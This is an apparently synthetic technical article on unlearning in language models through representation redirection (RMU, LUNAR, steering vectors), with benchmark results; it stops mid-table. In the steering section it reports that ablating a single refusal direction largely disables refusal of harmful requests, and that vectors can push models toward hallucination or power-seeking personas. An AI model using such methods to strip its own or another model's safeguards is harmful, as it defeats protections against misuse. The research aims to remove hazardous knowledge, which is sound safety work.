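# Unlearning in language models by redirecting internal representations: RMU, LUNAR and unlearning tokens

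## Background: what a model is asked to forget and how forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops using a particular part of what it learned but keeps its other abilities. The idea began with classifiers, such as programs that label images. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to specific passages of text in language models, after others had shown that such models can reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from their training data. One motive is privacy law, since Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Another is copyright, and more recent work targets knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

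Most unlearning methods train the model to make an unwanted answer less likely or a substitute answer more likely. A smaller group changes the internal vectors the model computes when the unwanted subject comes up. RMU (2024) moves those vectors to a random point. LUNAR (2025) moves them to a region that makes the model reply that it cannot answer, and UniErase (2025) gets a similar reply with a specially trained token.

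### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and then refines it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add to the vector:

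$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention block and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block. The vector $h_\ell$ is the model's *representation* of the token at that layer, which many papers call an activation. The running total of these outputs across layers is the *residual stream*. Researchers usually credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because every layer adds to the stream, a change at an early layer carries into all the later ones. A method can therefore spoil an answer by changing a vector many layers before the output.

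The MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them:

$$m = W f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ turns the incoming vector $x$ into a longer one, and the *down-projection* $W$ shortens the result back to the width of the stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a popular reading of this block as a key-value store, in which the first half matches a pattern and $W$ supplies what the block adds to the stream in response. On that reading, stored facts enter the stream through $W$, so $W$ is an obvious matrix to edit.

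After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$, where $h_L$ is the vector after the last layer $L$ and LN rescales it. In the text "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", the vector for "of" starts out as that of a common preposition. If the model has learned about Montenegro, an invented novelist, the final vector gives "Historical" a high score. To stop the model from giving that answer, one can train on the output probability or alter the vector before it reaches $W_U$.

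### The retrained model as the ideal

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the problem in its usual form. A developer has trained a model on some dataset and now wants it to forget part of that data, the *forget set*. Everything else is the *retain set*. The ideal outcome is the model that the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the aim as

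$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \text{dist}(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, $\mathcal{P}$ holds the distributions that a given method can reach, and $p_u$ is the best of them. In practice the retain set is often just a sample of ordinary text on which behaviour should stay the same.

Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data is often impractical. Meta trained even the small Llama 2 7B, which is often used in unlearning experiments, on about two trillion tokens. Deletion requests also arrive one at a time, and Jang and colleagues point out that each would require a new training run. Outsiders cannot retrain a model if its training data are private, an obstacle that Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) list alongside scale in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. For a broad subject such as virology, someone would also first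 have to find every document that taught the model about it.

So for a real model, the ideal usually isn't available to compare an unlearned model against. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using invented knowledge. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset.) The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these people appear nowhere else, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining authors produces the true reference model and takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

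TOFU's main score for forgetting compares the unlearned model with that reference. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability a model gives to several false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. They then use a statistical test to check whether these ratios follow the same distribution in the two models. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*, and a value above 0.05 means the test does not detect a difference between the models. A separate score, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so a single measurement near zero makes the whole score low.

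### ROUGE, and a wrong answer that scores 0.8

Many papers also report ROUGE, a cruder measure of how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts single shared words, while ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The recall version divides the count by the length of the reference.

For example, the reference answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten words, and a model that repeats it exactly scores 1.0. If the model ends the sentence with "Romance" instead, eight of the ten words still match and it scores 0.8, even though the only fact in the sentence is wrong. "I do not know the answer" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.1.

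A ROUGE score of zero is therefore a poor target on TOFU. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on questions about authors it had never encountered, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.98. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) instead uses the retrained model's ROUGE score as the target. Several competing methods in that study scored far below it, mostly because the models gave nonsensical replies.

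*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced PISTOL, a benchmark that avoids most of this trouble. PISTOL consists of synthetic sales and employment contracts, each with 20 attributes. Each attribute has one question with a very short answer. A script generates the names from random letters (one person is called Jkeq Cyfz), so none of the data comes from a language model, and a model that hasn't been trained on the contracts has almost no basis for guessing the answers. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), which introduced LUNAR, uses a PISTOL set with 20 contracts alongside TOFU in its experiments.

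To combine forgetting and retention in one number, PISTOL has the *Deviation Score*:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE1}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-\text{ROUGE1}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

The score is the distance from a perfect result, in which the model reproduces nothing from the forget set and everything from the retain set. A lower score is better. The formula treats zero as the target for forgetting, which is reasonable for random names but would be much less so for TOFU's full sentences.

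### Training on outputs, and how it fails

Three output-based methods are the usual comparisons. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to lower the probability of the forget-set text. Jang and colleagues found that larger models lost little or no general ability, though trying to forget many passages at once did substantial damage. On TOFU, which involves many more facts, Zhang and colleagues observed what they call catastrophic collapse, where utility falls to zero and the model produces gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. The collapse happens because the loss has no lower bound, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers at full strength even after the model has stopped giving them.

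*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, is their repair. Its loss depends on a ratio $q$: the probability that the model in training gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that a *frozen model* (an unchanged copy of the original) gives to the same answer. For one such answer the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log(1+q^{\beta})$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant, and training lowers the average of this over the forget set. As the ratio approaches zero the loss flattens out and the pressure fades. With an added loss on the retain set, NPO was the only method to pass the 0.05 mark when forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors while keeping most of its utility. What it leaves behind is a fluent model that fills the old sentence templates with false details. A retrained model might well do the same, but a user who wants the truth is no better off.

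The remaining approach trains the model to say "I don't know". One version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one, with the true answer as the rejected reply. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and instead fine-tuned on a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer", together with retain-set examples. Models trained this way typically also claim ignorance of things they should still know. This happened with commonsense questions in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who also object that a refusal is the wrong goal if the aim is to imitate a retrained model. The same objection applies to LUNAR and UniErase, which train models to say they can't answer or don't know. Whether it matters depends on the purpose. For a chatbot that should stay silent about a private person, a plain refusal is arguably better than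 an invented biography.

In PISTOL, Qiu and colleagues made a direct comparison by having Llama 2 7B forget one contract at a time. Each contract was either between two companies with many other contracts or between two companies, one of which had few others.

| Method | Many links: forget ROUGE-1 | Many links: retain ROUGE-1 | Deviation Score | Few links: forget ROUGE-1 | Few links: retain ROUGE-1 | Deviation Score |
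|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.521 | 0.845 | 54.4 | 0.267 | 0.805 | 33.1 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.880 | 39.8 | 0.363 | 0.897 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 0.300 | 0.902 | 31.6 | 0.242 | 0.933 | 25.1 |

None of these methods succeeded. Even DPO left a good part of the contract in the model, and every method also removed some of the content of contracts the model should have kept. Facts with many connections were harder to remove, especially for gradient ascent. All the methods were also highly sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step), so a published score partly reflects how much effort went into tuning it.

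### Hazardous knowledge: WMDP and MMLU

Tests of whether a model has forgotten dangerous subject matter can't use harmless invented authors, so they take a different form. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with the RMU method. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, so question counts differ between papers.) The benchmark is designed as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous material or a component of it, and removed anything they judged sensitive.

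Each question has four options. The evaluator compares the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Over all 3,668 questions, a guesser would score within about 1.5 percentage points of that 95% of the time. Before unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biosecurity questions and 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, while the larger Yi-34B reached 75.3% and 49.7%. The cybersecurity scores start much closer to chance, so a drop to 28% is a smaller achievement there than in biosecurity.

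WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so it uses chance accuracy as the target, which is probably too strict. A model that had never seen the hazardous papers would presumably still score above chance by using general biology or ruling out implausible options. WMDP is also more demanding than TOFU because the method cannot train on the test questions. The forget set consists of related research papers and code documents, and the unlearning has to generalise from those to the questions.

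MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much general knowledge the model retains, using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from college biology to computer science. Li and colleagues score it in the same way as WMDP. An unlearning method should lower the WMDP score to about 25% without lowering the MMLU score. LLMU, an output-based method from 2023, combines gradient ascent with substitute answers and a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. On Zephyr-7B it lowered biosecurity accuracy by only 4 points, to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

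### What a score is evidence of

Wrong answers, refusals and gibberish are all model outputs. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model starts to answer wrongly but gives the true answer the same probability as before. ROUGE misses this because it scores only the words the model produces. The probability ratio used by Maini and colleagues detects it, but is also computed from the model's outputs.

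Multiple-choice accuracy has the same limit. A score of 25% means that the four logits no longer track the right answer, which can happen because the knowledge is gone or because something downstream of it is broken. (A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has some of the knowledge, since it is hard to avoid the right answers so reliably without information about which they are.) Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This inference is sound for a model that never learned the material, but weaker for one that learned it and was then trained to lower the score.

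Ren and colleagues distinguish between methods that try to remove knowledge and methods that leave it in the model but suppress its expression. They place RMU and its relatives in the second group. A regulator enforcing a deletion request may insist on removal, whereas a company filtering its own chatbot may accept suppression. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider simple success scores useful for tracking progress but unsuitable where safety depends on the unlearning. They want evaluators to attack the model and to check how easily a little fine-tuning brings back the forgotten knowledge.

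## Steering vectors: directions that change what a model does

A *steering vector* is a direction that changes a model's behaviour in a predictable way when added to its activations. With a suitable vector, researchers can make a chat model more likely to invent facts or decline a request without changing its weights. This matters for unlearning because, if a shift in the residual stream makes a model say it can't answer, researchers could train the model to make that shift whenever an unwanted subject comes up.

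### From two groups of prompts to one vector

An early recipe, Activation Addition, needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues ran a model on a pair of prompts with opposite qualities, such as love and hate, and subtracted one activation from the other at a chosen layer. But any two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, and all of those differences end up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. The result is the *difference in means*:

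$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h_\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h_\ell(x), \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha r$$

$D^+$ holds prompts that show the behaviour and $D^-$ holds prompts that show its opposite. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. Subtracting the two averages cancels whatever the groups have in common, and accidental differences between individual prompts average out as the groups grow. When the prompts come in pairs, $r$ is also the fixed vector that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. But averaging doesn't remove a difference that runs through the whole dataset, so if every positive prompt is also longer, $r$ partly encodes length.

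Suppose a model has activations with only two coordinates. Prompts it answers average $(2,1)$ and prompts it declines average $(0,4)$. The vector from answering to declining is

$$r = (0,4) - (2,1) = (-2,3)$$

Adding $r$ at full strength moves an answered prompt's activation from $(3,1)$ to $(1,4)$, and adding it at half strength moves it to $(2,2.5)$. Even at full strength, the activation doesn't land exactly on the declined average, because it didn't start exactly on the answered average. The same full-strength shift moves a prompt that the model already declines from $(0,4)$ to $(-2,7)$, well past the other declined prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of the recipe. The shift is the same however much of the behaviour is already present, so $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine where the activation ends up.

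Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in, so that the two prompts in a pair differed by one token. They read the activations at that letter and later added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They chose the layer by testing every layer on held-out questions. Layer 13 and the layers next to it worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version.

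In the larger model, adding the hallucination vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the invented answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) hardly changed on the same kind of test, going from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, changed little. Larger multipliers made the text worse, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

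### The linear representation hypothesis

A single steering vector can work on prompts that its makers never saw. The usual explanation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which a network represents all the features it uses this way, from a weak version, in which it represents some of them this way.

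The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Later evidence comes largely from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. In a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. Later probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, showing that the model did represent the board linearly.

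A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims, about the *formation* of a representation and its *use*. Steering experiments provide evidence about use by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Theory is of limited help because the best-known proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, while steering usually works best in the middle of the network.

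The strong version is almost certainly false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. Linear methods can still find a circle because it lies in a plane, but no single direction can encode a position on it.

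Even the circle may suggest more continuity than there is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output stayed nearly constant around each day and then changed rapidly on the way to the next. The points in between did not represent times of day either. Naming a clock time rotated the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. By analogy, an activation halfway between "answers" and "declines" may be one that never occurs in normal use, and it need not produce a half-hearted answer.

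None of this refutes the weak version of the claim, but almost nothing could, because any counterexample can be counted as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. For unlearning by refusal, the claim then requires only that prompts the model answers and prompts it declines differ along a common direction at the chosen layer, and that the later layers turn a shift in that direction into a refusal.

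### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single difference-in-means vector accounted for most of the refusal of harmful requests in several chat models. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing its direction from the activations largely stopped them from refusing. So changing a single direction can largely control a behaviour that developers instil through extensive training, at least for harmful requests.

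Models also refuse for other reasons, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Adding any of the 11 vectors had much the same effect on whether the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The wording of the refusals varied with the vector, from citing a policy to asking for missing context.

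These results are more compatible than the two titles suggest. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine close to zero, so 0.5 is a large overlap. Joad and colleagues found that the different refusals share a core of features and also have others specific to a topic or style. The choice of declined prompts therefore matters to someone who wants a model to say "I don't know this person" rather than "I can't help with that", even if either choice would stop the model from answering.

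### Training the vector

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, object to computing the vector from a prompt that already contains the answer. In one of their test questions, the choice is whether to keep a buried gold deposit secret or report it. They filled in the letter for keeping it secret, added a wealth-seeking vector built by the averaging recipe, and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue, but the model recommended honesty. An activation at an answer letter such as "A" evidently need not represent what the model writes next.

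Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), treats the vector as something to train. The data are questions $q$, each with a full reply $y_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a full reply $y_O$ that shows the opposite. The model's weights stay fixed and only the vector $v$ changes, starting from zero. At each step the method draws a sign $d$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and adds $dv$ to the activations at one layer. Let $G$ be the resulting change in the log-probability of a reply:

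$$G(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid h(q)+dv)}{\pi(y\mid h(q))}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the layers above the intervention, which turn activations into replies. Training then solves

$$\min_v\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(d\,\beta\,\big(G(y_T)-G(y_O)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This is the DPO loss with a vector in place of a new set of weights. When $d=+1$, the loss falls if adding $v$ favours the target reply. When $d=-1$, it falls if subtracting $v$ favours the opposite reply, so one vector has to work in both directions. At the start $v$ is zero, both gains are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If adding $v$ doubles the probability of the target reply and halves that of the other, then with $\beta=1$ the loss for that example drops to about 0.22.

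BiPO moved the model over a wider range than two averaging methods on four personas, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 4. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 1.67 for power-seeking without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO also substantially improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while the averaging methods barely affected it. MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% for the unsteered model. The vectors also worked in two other models fine-tuned from Llama 2, one on Chinese text, which suggests that fine-tuning left these directions mostly in place.

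Cao and colleagues' method needs a training run for every behaviour, whereas the averaging method needs only forward passes. They also tested a small number of behaviours, and steering looks less dependable when researchers test it more widely.

### When steering fails

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that difference-in-means vectors raised the preference for the target answer on average, but lowered it on 29% to 43% of individual test questions, depending on the prompt format. On the six hardest datasets, they lowered it on about half of the questions.

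Their main predictor of success was agreement within the training data. A vector works better when the individual differences averaged to create it have similar directions. Braun's (2026) thesis on the same problem, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a constant shift is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that one could compute before steering. Their best measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $r$ divided by the total variance within the two groups:

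$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the answered prompts lie at $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and the declined ones at $(0,5)$ and $(0,3)$. The ratio is then $13/2$, or 6.5. If the answered prompts were at $(7,1)$ and $(-3,1)$ instead, their average and $r$ would be the same, but the ratio would be only 0.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of steering was 0.76, which accounts for a little over half of the variance. The ratio is a useful check, but a correlation can't show that better separation makes steering work.

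A vector can also succeed on its test for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms, with A standing for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With A as "expected", B as "taboo" and C as "normal", the push towards the intended meaning fell from 4.63 to −0.33 on a log-likelihood scale, but the push towards the old letters was still 3.00, so the vectors had mostly captured the letters. This is a more systematic version of Cao and colleagues' complaint. The problem isn't universal. On another dataset of moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning, and the problem appeared mainly in later layers than the ones Panickssery and colleagues steered.

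Other ways of intervening on a model's internal computation have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, none based on difference in means, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Results from one or two models are therefore weak evidence of how a method will work on others, and the same applies to unlearning methods built on these ideas.

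### From steering to unlearning

*UniErase* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU and LUNAR as "steering-vector-like" and cites Cao and colleagues for the comparison. The label fits loosely. Like steering, both methods deliberately move activations to a chosen place, but neither trains its vector on preferences. LUNAR takes a difference in means, and RMU draws a direction at random.

Ordinary steering uses extra code to add a vector to the activations at run time and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave that code out. The operator also needs a way to recognise the forbidden subject, because a refusal vector added to every prompt would make the model decline everything. RMU and LUNAR instead train the weights so that the model produces the altered activation on the forget set and its usual activation on the retain set. There is no separate vector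 to remove, and the model has to learn to recognise the subject during training.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give a loss that shows how to turn steering into training. With $w$ as a unit vector for some concept, $c$ as its length and $\lambda$ as the weight on retention, it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\lVert h-(h^{\text{frozen}}+c\,w)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\lVert h-h^{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

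One way to set the target for a forget-set activation is to add a constant shift to $h^{\text{frozen}}$, the activation the frozen model would have computed. LUNAR does this, using its unlearning vector as the shift. RMU instead leaves $h^{\text{frozen}}$ out of the forget term and pushes every forget-set activation towards the same point.

In the two-dimensional example, adding $r=(-2,3)$ moves the answered prompts from $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,4)$ and $(-1,4)$, which are as far apart as before. The displacement therefore preserves whatever distinguished one forgotten fact from another, and subtracting $r$ would recover the original positions exactly. A fixed destination at $(0,4)$ would put both prompts at the same point, erasing those distinctions at that layer to the extent that training reaches the destination.

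RMU and LUNAR therefore differ in two ways, since RMU's target is a random destination and LUNAR's is a meaningful displacement. Comparing them can't show which difference causes a result. Dang and colleagues tested one of the other two combinations, a random displacement, on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance, and MMLU fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. A model can evidently fall to chance on WMDP without all of its forget-set activations being pushed toward a single point.

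## RMU: sending forget-set representations to a random point

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from the same 2024 paper as the WMDP benchmark. The first version, CUT, used a steering vector to push the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. After further tests, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and that the direction wasn't important. RMU therefore still lengthens the activations but replaces the novice direction with a random one.

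### The loss, and one step of training

Before training starts, RMU draws a vector $u$ of length 1 and multiplies it by the coefficient $c$. The product $cu$ is the point to which all forget-set representations should move. Training then lowers

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\ell(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\ell(t)-h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

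The index $t$ runs over the $|x|$ tokens of a text $x$, and $h_\ell(t)$ is the token's representation after layer $\ell$ in the model under training. The forget term is the average squared distance between $h_\ell(t)$ and the target. The retain term is the average squared distance between $h_\ell(t)$ and the frozen model's representation of the same token, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its weight.

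For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose $\ell=7$, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. In each training step, the model processes a batch of hazardous text up to layer 7, which gives the forget term. The model and its frozen copy then both process a batch of ordinary text, and the difference between their layer-7 representations gives the retain term. The optimiser lowers the total loss by changing only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. Training doesn't have to run the layers after 7, which saves memory. To remove two subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between updates on biosecurity text and updates on cybersecurity text.

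Suppose the model's representations had only two coordinates, with $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $c=10$, so that the target is $(6,8)$. A forget-set token at $(3,1)$ adds $3^2+7^2=58$ to the loss. If training has shifted a retain-set token from $(1,2)$ to $(1.1,2)$, the squared shift is only 0.01, but with $\alpha=1200$ it adds 12, so even small changes to the representations of ordinary text raise the loss noticeably. The gradient on the forget-set token is proportional to its distance from the target, so it shrinks as the token gets closer, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

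The model starts as an exact copy of the frozen model, so the retain term is already zero and training would change nothing without the forget term. With only the forget term, the three MLP blocks could lower the loss by sending every text to the same point, whether it was about anthrax or baking. The forget term covers every token of a hazardous text, including words like "the" and "of", so the model would also handle ordinary sentences worse. The retain term forces the model to tell hazardous contexts from others.

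*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* shows how the balance between the terms worked out on Llama 2 7B when $c$ was 300:

| $\alpha$ | Forget ROUGE-1 (lower is better) | Retain ROUGE-1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.451 |
| 300 | 0.322 | 0.749 |
| 600 | 0.750 | 0.932 |
| 1200 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| 1600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With $\alpha$ at 10, the model lost more than half of what it should have kept, and with $\alpha$ at 1600 it forgot nothing. Larger values of $c$ didn't produce a good compromise either. Of the 25 combinations tested, every one that kept retain ROUGE-1 above 0.8 left forget ROUGE-1 at 0.575 or higher.

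The forget term affects the representations in two ways, which Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, separate algebraically. For representations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with mean $\bar z$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-cu\rVert^2=\lVert\bar z-cu\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Training therefore moves the whole group towards $cu$ and shrinks the differences within it. In their example, a model should forget that a fictitious author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If every representation in these sentences reaches $cu$, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer about each.

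The target has to stay fixed for unlearning to work. Dang and colleagues found that a related method failed to unlearn when it drew a new random vector at every step, which they attribute to conflicting updates cancelling each other.

### What "random" means here

Li and colleagues draw each entry of RMU's $u$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and scale the result to length 1, so no entry can be negative. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the same procedure. This differs from the usual meaning of a random direction, which is one that is equally likely to point anywhere. One way to get such a direction is to draw each entry from a bell curve centred on zero, and in thousands of dimensions two vectors drawn this way are almost perpendicular.

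Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent draws with $d$ entries each, before scaling, which doesn't affect angles. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a mean of 1/2, and its square has a mean of 1/3. The product of two independent ones has a mean of 1/4. Summing over $d$ entries gives

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\approx\frac{d/4}{\sqrt{d/3}\,\sqrt{d/3}}=\frac{3}{4}$$

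The vector $\mathbf{1}$, whose entries are all 1, has length $\sqrt d$, so

$$\cos(a,\mathbf{1})\approx\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d/3}\,\sqrt{d}}=\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\approx0.87$$

Two draws are therefore about 41 degrees apart, and each is about 30 degrees from the all-ones direction. Both angles are very stable because Zephyr-7B's representations have 4,096 entries. At that size, the cosine between two draws typically varies by only about 0.005. Since $0.87^2$ is about 0.75, about three quarters of the target's squared length lies along the all-ones direction in every run, and only the remaining quarter depends on the draw.

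*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes $u$ as purely random and without semantic control. The vector contains no information about virology or hacking, because it is drawn without using any text. But different random seeds give mostly the same direction, so stable results across seeds would be weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter.

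Vectors with mixed signs are a better test of whether the all-positive direction matters. Chen and colleagues' own variant draws each entry as +1 or −1, which makes the vector nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. On Zephyr-7B, it reached about the same biosecurity score as RMU (28.5% against 28.8%). The all-positive direction is therefore probably not essential, although the variant also differs from RMU by scaling each coordinate by its importance to the forget set.

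The shared component could also behave differently in other architectures. Standard layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean before the next block processes it, which would remove the all-ones part of the target. The models in Li and colleagues' experiments use a variant, RMSNorm, that rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, so that part remains.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. The biosecurity forget set consisted of research papers from PubMed. The cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub that Mixtral had rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

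The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary programming text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

The table gives scores before and after unlearning. All are percentages of correct answers except MT-Bench, the conversation test.

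| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
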